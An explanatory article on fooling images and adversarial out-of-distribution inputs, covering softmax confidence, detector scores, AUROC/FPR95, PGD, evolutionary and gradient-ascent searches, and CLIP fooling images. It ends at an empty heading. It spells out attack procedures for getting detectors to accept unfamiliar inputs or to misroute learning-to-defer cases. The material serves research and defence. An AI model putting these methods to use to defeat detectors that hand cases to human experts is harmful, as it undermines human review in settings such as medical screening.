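# Fooling images and adversarially optimized out-of-distribution inputs

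## The basic concepts of confidence, novelty and fooling images

A fooling image is a synthetic image that people find unrecognizable but that an image classifier assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. Researchers find these images with a program that repeatedly alters an image and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's output for a chosen class. Fooling images are studied as adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has optimized to make a machine-learning system go wrong. This research overlaps with out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs that are unlike a system's training data.

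*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) includes a well-known example, an image with red stitching on a white background. AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, labeled it a baseball with at least 99.6% certainty, but a person who did not know the label would not recognize a baseball in it.

A wrong label is a bigger problem in a system that is supposed to hand over to a person when its confidence is low. Engineers call one family of such systems learning to defer, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) describes as allocating difficult or critical decisions to a human expert. The usual examples are medical. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 screening mammograms to study where to set a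 "rule-out" threshold, the AI risk score below which no radiologist would need to read a scan. Whatever score such a system uses, that score has to identify correctly which cases need a person. AlexNet labelled the stitched pattern a baseball with 99.6% confidence, so no rule based on confidence would have sent the image to a person, though a sensible one would have done so at 30%.

### From logits to confidence

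A classifier with three classes ends its computation with three raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and then divides each result by the total:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

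Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and bird, and gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for bird. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 84.4%.

Dividing by the total forces the probabilities to add up to one, with no share for "none of these". A photograph of a teapot must therefore come out as some mixture of cat, dog and bird. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, traced fooling images partly to this closed design. They argued that adding an "other" class is only a limited remedy, because nobody can train on examples of every unknown object. Softmax also does not guarantee that the teapot will get a low confidence, such as a third for each class, because it depends only on the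 differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −6, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce the same 84.4% as strong evidence for a cat.

The exponential also magnifies small changes. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 7 while the others stay the same, confidence goes from 84.4% to 99.1%. A search can also raise confidence by lowering the competing logits. If they fall to −2 and −3 while the cat logit stays at 4, confidence in cat reaches 99.7%, although the evidence for a cat has not grown. Bendale and Boult suspected that many fooling images work this way, because they found large regions of very low activation in the networks' responses to these images.

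The problem appears in a mild form even without optimizing the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, whose confidence averaged 91%. They concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence. But they also found that these probabilities tend to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high, and a detector can rely on that difference alone.

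### Unfamiliar inputs and the scores that flag them

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the kind of data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a new photograph from one of those classes is in-distribution. Researchers usually divide OOD inputs by how hard they are to detect. For this classifier, photographs of other kinds of objects are near-OOD, while pictures that differ in both style and content, such as handwritten digits, are far-OOD and generally easier to detect.

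*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found several research communities working on nearly the same problem under different names. In novelty detection, the training data usually contain only normal cases, treated as a single class. For example, a model trained on many intact parts must flag a damaged one. In OOD detection and open-set recognition, the system must also classify the familiar inputs.

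All of these methods compute a detector score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Here a higher score always means "more like the training data". If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the input; otherwise it flags the input, which can raise a warning or call in a person. The simplest score is the confidence itself, which the literature calls maximum softmax probability (MSP).

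In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed an energy score from the logits. They took the logarithm of the softmax total and called the result negative energy. For the logits 4, 2 and 1 it is log 64.7, or 4.17. For −6, −8 and −9 it is −5.83, so the score differs between two inputs that have the same confidence. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. A threshold of 9 would accept the photograph and flag the house number.

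Distance scores use a network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, accounting for how widely the training features spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) uses the distance to the closest training examples instead. Both distances are negated to follow the convention that a higher score means a more familiar input. Two other scores that recur in the literature are GEN, a generalized entropy of the softmax probabilities, and ODIN, which slightly alters the input to raise the network's confidence and rescales the logits before taking the maximum probability.

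These are all called post-hoc detectors because engineers can compute them from an already trained network. Each detector score is a function of the input pixels, just like a logit, so a search that can raise a logit can, in principle, raise a detector score too.

### AUROC and FPR95

A stricter threshold lets fewer strange inputs through but sends more ordinary cases to people. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel used an equivalent definition, the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

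If five in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and five OOD inputs have scores of 0.96, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, there are 25 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input. The inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five OOD inputs. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than every OOD input except the one at 0.96, and the input at 0.70 scores higher than three. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

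The second common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.70. The OOD inputs at 0.96 and 0.80 then pass, and FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 is often the more useful measure for a system that hands cases over to people, because it is closer to what an operator would want to know, which is how many OOD inputs the system will miss if experts can review one in twenty ordinary cases.

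Now suppose an attacker alters the five OOD inputs until they score 0.999, 0.998, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93. The in-distribution inputs score higher in only six of the 25 comparisons, so AUROC falls to 24%. FPR95 is 100%. An AUROC this far below 50% means that the detector is systematically wrong rather than guessing at random. It rates the altered inputs as more typical of the training data than most real examples. Reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because the reversed detector would have an AUROC of 76% on the altered inputs but 16% on the unaltered ones, and an attacker who learned of the reversal would push the scores the other way. AUROC can fall even lower for real detectors. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that changing each pixel by at most 8/255 reduced the AUROC of maximum softmax probability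 to 3.76% on CIFAR-10.

### Three attacks, and the ordinary adversarial example

The stitched baseball and the altered inputs in the toy example come from different attacks, and results for one do not apply to the other. To make a fooling image, the attacker may start from a blank canvas or random static and change it without limit so that the model assigns a high probability to some class. The only other condition is that people should not recognize that class in the image.

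To get a detector to accept an OOD input, an attacker starts from a particular one, such as a photograph of a house number shown to an animal classifier, and tries to raise its detector score above the threshold. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so a person still sees a house number. When the starting point is a noise image and the score is the classifier's confidence, the result is adversarial noise. We learn more about the detector from a successful attack of this kind than from a fooling image, because the detector may have correctly flagged the original and yet it accepts an almost identical copy.

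An attacker can also lower the score of an in-distribution input until the system rejects it, even though the classifier's label may still be correct. People then have to deal with the false alarm. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the component that decides who handles each case, and showed that small changes to the inputs can misdirect cases or overload an expert. They gave the hypothetical example of a specialist who is paid per case and has an accomplice steer cases their way.

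Some published evaluations alter only the OOD inputs, some only the in-distribution ones, and some both. In the experiments of *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), altering both gave a lower AUROC than altering either alone, so two figures with the same name may come from attacks of quite different severity.

An ordinary adversarial example is a real, familiar input altered slightly so that the model's output becomes wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, and got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Such an image still has a correct label, which a person would give on seeing it, whereas no class is correct for a fooling image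 or an altered OOD input, so the model should decline to classify it.

Szegedy and colleagues also showed that a classifier's accuracy on randomly altered images poorly predicts its accuracy on images altered by optimization. They added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Optimized changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Similarly, a detector's good record on unfamiliar inputs that turn up by chance poorly predicts how it will do on inputs optimized to fool it.

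### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), a budget of 0.01 lets a pixel at 0.50 end up anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Ordinary image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 apart, so 0.01 is about two and a half levels. Stoica and colleagues tested budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 (about 0.03).

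Such a small change is enough because an image has many pixels and the attacker can change all of them at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, changing each value by at most ε can shift the sum by up to ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.01 and an average weight of 0.1, the shift is about 3.1. This is slightly more than the three-point increase that raised the confidence in "cat" from 84.4% to 99.1%.

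Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in one step. They computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a small change would raise the model's error, and moved each pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps:

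1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to every pixel. To get an OOD input accepted, the objective is the detector score; to get an in-distribution input rejected, it is minus the score.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
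5. Repeat from step 2.

As an example, a pixel has an original value of 0.500, a budget of 0.010 and a step size of 0.004. Its random starting value is 0.503. If the gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 0.507. The next step would take it to 0.511, but clipping limits it to 0.510. If the gradient then turns negative because changes elsewhere in the image have altered what this pixel contributes, it drops to 0.506. Stoica and colleagues ran 40 such steps.

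PGD needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients, and it is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The classifier's error levelled off after a few steps and ended at a similar value each time, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. They allowed that isolated, far worse inputs might still exist. Their evidence also concerned classification error, and a detector's score may be harder to maximize, for instance if it is flat almost everywhere and the gradient does not show how to change the image. An AUROC measured under PGD is therefore only an upper estimate of the detector's performance against the best possible attack. A lower limit, called a guaranteed AUROC, requires a proof that covers every image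 within the budget.

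## Evolving images that a classifier is certain about

The stitched baseball came from an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a set of candidate images, keeps the ones that score better and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by following gradients. The evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so anyone who can send images to a classifier and read the class probabilities it returns can run it. Security researchers call this a black-box attack, and call attacks that need gradients, such as PGD, white-box attacks.

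### An archive with one champion per class

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of robot design, where it would look for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. For fooling images, the kinds are the classes. For AlexNet the archive therefore has 1,000 places, and each place holds a champion, the image that has so far received the highest probability for that class. The search runs as follows:

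1. Generate random images, show them to the network and fill the archive with the best one for each class.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random.
3. Copy it and change the copy at random (a mutation).
4. Show the copy to the network and read the probabilities for all 1,000 classes.
5. For every class in which the copy beats the current champion, put the copy in the champion's place.
6. Repeat from step 2.

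Suppose the classifier gives the current starfish champion a 30% probability of being a starfish, and the algorithm mutates the jellyfish champion. The new image gets 4% for jellyfish but 35% for starfish, so it becomes the starfish champion. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. It helps when every small change to the current starfish image lowers its score, because a better starting point may turn up in another class. But Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time, so the shared archive mainly saved computation.

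### Two ways to encode an image

The effect of a random mutation depends on how the algorithm stores the image. In the pixel encoding, an image for AlexNet is a list of 196,608 numbers, which give the hue, saturation and brightness of each of 256 × 256 pixels. The numbers start out random. At first, each has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, so a mutation alters nearly 20,000 of them on average. This rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers change independently, neighbouring pixels don't tend to be alike, and the resulting images look like television static.

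The other encoding stores a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it once for every pixel draws the whole image. Evolution adds nodes to the CPPN, changes the weights between them and selects each node's function, which can be sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear.

These functions make CPPN images regular. Suppose x and y run from −1 to 1 and a CPPN sets the brightness to sin(20y). Brightness then depends only on height and repeats every 0.31 units, which gives about six horizontal stripes. If a mutation changes the 20 to 40, the image has about thirteen stripes. The pixel encoding would need tens of thousands of coordinated changes to do the same. If the CPPN passes x through a Gaussian such as exp(−x²), the left and right halves of the image mirror each other, because x = −0.5 and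 x = 0.5 both give 0.78.

CPPNs can also draw things that people recognize. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. They named some of the results, and AlexNet's first guess was often related to the name. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that evolution would also produce recognizable images when AlexNet chose the parents, but most of the images they got were unrecognizable.

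### Results on digits and photographs

The first target was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an error rate below 1%. In fewer than 50 generations, the pixel encoding produced images of static for each of the ten digits that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

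Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from only 60,000 images. AlexNet had learned from far more, taken from the ImageNet collection of photographs, and it was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the static images was 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although the images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Images evolved with the CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many reached 99.99%.

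For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs that it had not trained on. The median was 86.7% for the photographs it classified correctly, 33.7% for those it got wrong and 60.3% overall. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning of error on ordinary photographs. But a system that accepted images with at least 86.7% confidence and sent the rest to a person would send away half of the photographs that AlexNet gets right, and would still accept a typical CPPN image for more than half of the classes.

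### Why dogs and cats were harder

The CPPN search did badly on one block of about 130 classes, nearly all dog and cat breeds. ImageNet has far more classes for these animals than for, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations, which could both be true.

One possible explanation is that the network was trained on so many images of dogs and cats, and uses so many units to tell them apart, that it has overfitted less to these classes than to others. If so, larger training sets would make networks harder to fool.

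The other explanation is competition in the softmax. An image that gets a high logit for "Japanese spaniel" will probably also get a high logit for "Blenheim spaniel", and the softmax divides the probability between them, so neither can exceed 50% if their logits are equal. For 99% confidence in one of them, its logit must be 4.6 higher than the other, even if all other classes have negligible probability. A pattern that raised the logits of all 130 breeds equally could not give any single breed more than 0.8%. On this account, more classes would make high confidence harder to reach, but the network might still respond to the image as strongly as to a real dog. An application that added up the probabilities of all the breeds to decide whether a picture shows a dog could then be fooled as easily as before.

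In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) later tried to fool ResNet-50, a newer network, with plain images in which they altered only five pixels. The attack failed for almost all classes, and the dog and cat classes were again among the most resistant. Kumano and colleagues also suspected that the softmax was the cause. But ResNet-50 had learned from the same photographs, with the same surplus of dogs and cats, so this result fits both explanations. Adding up the probabilities over all the breeds would be a more direct test, because if the softmax is the cause, the total should be high for images that get a low confidence for every single breed.

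### Transfer to other networks

One way to try to catch fooling images is to show every input to a second network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this first with two networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved on one network got the same label from the other, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The second network was usually less confident, and only 6.1% of the images got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both. For the digit networks, fewer images kept their label (46.0%), but more got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both (27.3%).

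Agreement was much lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. A system that deferred whenever the two networks disagreed would have caught about four in five of these images.

Checking images with a second network would work less well against an attacker who included that network in the search. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with an ensemble of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a close relative of AlexNet), using the average of the three confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70% from each network, so all three gave the image the wrong label. The ensemble did make the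 search harder, since the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations.

Searching against several networks at once can also produce images that work on other networks. In *Shared Visual Abstractions*, White (2019) used random search to arrange strokes of ink so that six classifiers would give the drawing a chosen label, then printed and photographed the results. The print for "tick" also scored very high on seven other networks, one of which gave it a higher score than any of the 50 real tick photographs in ImageNet's validation set. However, twelve students all chose correctly every time when White showed them pairs of such drawings and four possible labels. The drawings are therefore not fooling images in the strict sense, and their success on other networks may depend on features that people also use.

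### Newer networks and simpler searches

AlexNet, from 2012, had the wrong top label for 42.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so better networks might be harder to fool. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020. They ran each attack with the original settings and again with a larger population and more generations. They also added their own simpler search, which changes one pixel at a time. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and the number of images each search showed the network per class.

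| Search | Images per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Pixel encoding, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Pixel encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| One pixel at a time | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

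With the original settings, the two AlexNet results are close to those of 2014, which were 88.11% for CPPNs and 21.59% for static. The static result was low because the search had stopped too early. In the extended runs, which used about six times as many images, static did slightly better than CPPNs, so the large training set had only made the search longer.

Newer networks were also not consistently harder to fool. ViT-B/16 classifies photographs far better than AlexNet, yet it was much easier to fool with static and reached a median of 95% within the original budget. ResNet-50 resisted both evolutionary attacks best but was still vulnerable to the one-pixel search.

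That search, which Gupta and colleagues call SPOOF, modifies a single image, with no population or archive. It starts from a black image and repeatedly sets a random colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, keeping the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. The final images were still almost entirely black, with 1.25% to 3.62% of their pixels altered. On AlexNet the search took 12 minutes for all 1,000 classes, while the extended CPPN run took about 74 hours. On ResNet-50 the mean confidence was 79.53%, well below the median of 98.02%, so the search did poorly on a minority of classes. Starting from random noise instead of a black image made the attack harder, especially on ResNet-50.

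Kumano and colleagues asked how few pixels could make a classifier certain. They used differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidates, each a short list of pixel positions and colours. It makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps it if the confidence rises. On VGG16, a network trained on CIFAR-10, five altered pixels on a black background gave an average confidence of 99% in every class. The plain black image had 0% for most classes. The attack was less reliable in other settings. On a blue background, it could not get VGG16 to classify the image as a car, and on a ResNet-50 trained on the same data, five pixels on black left "car" and "dog" at 0%.

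They also worked out when such an image must exist for a simple model. Take a linear classifier with two classes, a black image and pixel values between 0 and 1. Setting a pixel to 1 raises the first class's logit, relative to the second's, by the difference between the two classes' weights for that pixel. An attacker who may alter k pixels does best by choosing the k largest differences, and can reach a confidence of M exactly when

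(sum of the k largest weight differences) ≥ ln(M / (1 − M))

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five pixels are enough if their weight differences average 0.92. The right-hand side grows slowly as M approaches one, reaching 9.2 for 99.99%, so a few more pixels can turn moderate confidence into near certainty.

Five pixels are only 0.01% of a full-sized ImageNet picture, and the five-pixel attack mostly failed there after trying about 250,000 images per class. A much longer search, with 30 million tries, did find a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. SPOOF uses far fewer tries, 50,000 per class, because it can alter any number of pixels.

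Kumano and colleagues also projected the features that VGG16 computes just before its logits onto two dimensions, and found that the five-pixel images lay close to real photographs of the class they imitated. They concluded that detectors which compare an input's features with those of the training data could not tell these images from real photographs. A two-dimensional projection can hide differences in the full set of features, so this result is more a reason to test such detectors on these images than evidence of how they would perform.

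### Models that connect images and text

CLIP, a model from 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It converts an image and a caption into vectors and scores how closely their directions match, with a maximum of 1. Even a well-fitting caption scores only about 0.3 with a real photograph, which leaves room for other images to score higher. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that would outscore real photographs on many captions at once.

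One of their methods needed only CLIP's scores. It evolved the 3,136 numbers that an image generator's decoder turns into a picture, rather than changing pixels directly. Each candidate's fitness was its lowest score over the captions for 25 ImageNet classes, so it had to match all of them to do well. After 50,000 rounds of about 28 candidates each, the final image scored higher than 97.92% of real photographs from those classes, with each photograph compared on its own class's caption. It also scored higher than 74% of photographs from the other 975 classes, whose captions the search had never used. Adding this one image to a database could therefore disrupt image searches for many different terms.

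Freiberger and colleagues traced the weakness to a gap between the regions where CLIP places images and captions. When they shifted the two regions towards each other, the evolved image beat only 1.28% of the photographs, but a new image evolved against the shifted model beat 38.64%. The shift helped, but testing it only on the old image would have overstated how much. They found that two newer models of this type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable, though they tested these only with images made by gradient methods.

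Similar images can appear when nobody is trying to fool a model. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the human visitors with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session the model repeatedly chose parents from 15 CPPN images to produce the next 15, and after 20 generations it published one image with a title. To make its choices more varied, the researchers prompted it with up to 1,000 different personalities. With many personalities, 10–20% of the published images were busy patterns that people could not interpret. Such patterns were almost absent under the other settings. Earle and colleagues compared them to the fooling images of 2014 but did not measure how confident the model was about them. They proposed having the model caption each pattern several times to check whether the captions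 agree.

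## Making fooling images by gradient ascent

An evolutionary search has to try each change to find out whether it helps. An attacker who has the network's weights can instead calculate, for every pixel at once, how a small change would affect the output. The calculation is called backpropagation, and engineers also use it to train networks. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

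1. Start with a plain image, such as the average of all the training photographs, or with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read the target class's score.
3. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel value.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small step size and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the confidence is high enough.

Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of red in one pixel and falls by 1 for each unit of blue in another. With a step size of 0.01, the red value goes up by 0.03 and the blue value goes down by 0.01. These changes raise the score by about 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.10. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and each one with a non-zero gradient adds to the increase. PGD works in much the same way but keeps the image within a set distance of the starting image, a limit that gradient ascent doesn't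 impose here.

### Climbing the logit or the probability

The score can be the class's logit or its softmax probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what a network had learned about each class. They used the logit because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The derivatives of the softmax show how much this matters. If p is the target's probability and q is a rival's, then

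change in p per unit of the target's logit = p(1 − p)

change in p per unit of the rival's logit = −pq

In the earlier example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and bird give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. A small increase in the cat logit raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.132 per unit. Lowering the dog logit raises it at a rate of 0.096, and lowering the bird logit at a rate of 0.035. Apart from rounding, the dog and bird rates add up to the cat rate, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Removing evidence for every other class therefore raises the probability as much as adding the same amount of evidence for a cat. When Simonyan and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the probability, the class was less visible in the images.

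Climbing the logit has the opposite weakness, because the logits of similar classes, such as dog breeds, may rise together and keep the confidence in each one low. Simonyan and colleagues did not report confidences, so their images did not show how badly the network could be fooled. Someone making a fooling image has good reason to climb the probability, since the system uses that number. In practice it is easier to climb the logarithm of the probability. The probability changes with the logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when 1,000 classes are equally likely, so the first steps would be tiny. The logarithm changes at a rate of 1 − p, which is close to one at the start.

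### How constraints turn static into objects

Simonyan and colleagues did not let the logit rise at any cost. They maximized

logit of the target class − λ × (sum of squared pixel values)

with pixel values measured from the average training image, which was also their starting point. The constant λ sets a price on contrast. In a linear model, where each pixel has a fixed weight w, the best value for a pixel is w/(2λ), so the price discourages large changes to pixels that contribute little. In a deep network the weights in effect change as the image changes, and the search has to find the balance step by step. The resulting images contained recognizable parts of objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

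Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlexNet to measure how confident the network would be. They used gradient ascent to raise a class's softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little random noise (standard deviation 1/255) and stopping at 99.99% confidence. Without a penalty on contrast, the search reached that level quickly, and the images were mostly unrecognizable. Changing the starting noise produced different images for the same class, so each class has many such images.

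*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* then adds constraints. One is weight decay, which multiplies the image's difference from the average by 0.99 at every step. This has the same effect as a penalty on squared pixel values. If the gradient keeps adding 0.002 to a pixel, the pixel stops moving about 0.2 from the average, where the decay removes as much as the gradient adds. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign stays near the average. With this constraint, the average confidence was 98.59%.

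In another version they used a weaker decay, multiplying by 0.999, blurred the image very slightly after each step, and reset the faintest 20% of pixels to the average. Over many steps, even this slight blur removes any fine detail that the gradient does not keep restoring. Finally, they blurred more strongly and took smaller gradient steps. The blur and decay do not shrink with the gradient step, so they had far more influence on the result. Many classes then never reached 99%, but some of the images were clearer.

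The network was AlexNet throughout, so the optimizer's constraints determined whether an image looked like static or like parts of an object. The evidence is a set of example images, which Nguyen and colleagues did not ask people to identify. The more recognizable images give little reassurance about the network, because an attacker can leave the constraints out. Even with weight decay, AlexNet's average confidence was well above 86.7%, its median confidence for photographs it classifies correctly.

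### The same search on an adversarially trained classifier

Changing the network can also make the images recognizable. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At each training step, they first altered the photographs with PGD to raise the network's error. They limited the total change to an image, computed as the square root of the sum of squared changes, to 3. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a change of 3 is about 0.008 per value, or two brightness levels out of 256.

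To generate a picture of a class, they started from a blurry random image with the typical colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient steps towards the class. They limited the total change to 40, or about 0.1 per value. Randomly selected pictures showed recognizable animals and objects.

The starting image helped the search somewhat, but it does not explain the whole result. In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier for nine broad groups of animals, starting from photographs of one group and taking 500 steps towards another. The limit on the change was 300, or about 0.77 per value, which is very loose for values that run from 0 to 1. The results still looked like the target animals. Santurkar and colleagues explained this by the training, which stops a network from relying on patterns too faint for people to see, so the gradient has to point towards changes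 that people can see.

Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their images with the Inception Score, which has the weakness that fooling images exploit because it relies on a classifier's confidence. The score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each picture and the predicted classes vary. The generated ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, better than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and where lower is better, they got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that their pictures were in effect adversarial examples, which made the scoring classifier confident as well as the one used to generate them.

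The robust network was also only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 57.4% for AlexNet. Because the aim was to make good pictures, the experiments did not test whether a different search, such as evolving patterns with CPPNs, could still find unrecognizable images that the robust network classifies with high confidence.

### Optimizing at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated natural-looking pictures using ordinary CLIP models that had no adversarial training. They maximized CLIP's similarity score between the image and a target caption. They adjusted components at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, all at once, rather than adjusting the image's pixels directly. To form the image, they enlarged each component to full size, added them up and squeezed the total into the range from 0 to 1.

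A row of four pixels shows why this helps. Suppose their gradients are 3, 1, 2 and −2. An ordinary step moves the pixels in those proportions, so the last one gets darker while its neighbour gets brighter. Suppose instead that the row is the sum of three components, with one, two and four values, each enlarged to four pixels by copying. The single value affects all four pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, 4. The two values in the next component each affect half the row, so their gradients are 4 and 0. The last component has the original four gradients. The changes in the three components add up, so the pixels move in the proportions 11, 9, 6 and 2. All four get brighter, and neighbours move by similar amounts. Static forms when neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, so the search builds up broad shapes much faster.

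Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction and added noise, using 32 random variants at each of 100 steps, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models. A pattern that works only at one exact position gains little under these shifts. They compared three versions of the search: adjusting the pixels directly produced static, adding the shifts, noise and three models produced some structure, and adding the components as well produced a coherent picture. They also had to penalize similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the search from writing the caption's words into the picture.

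Most of the evidence is again example pictures, with no ratings by people, and Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between runs and captions. They also found that the detail in a generated picture weakens at finer scales at the rate typical of photographs. This is only weak evidence that the picture is natural, because the coarse components favour broad shapes. The full-resolution component can still represent any image, including static, so CLIP still has the same fooling images, and the method only makes the search unlikely to reach one in 100 steps.

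### One image for many captions

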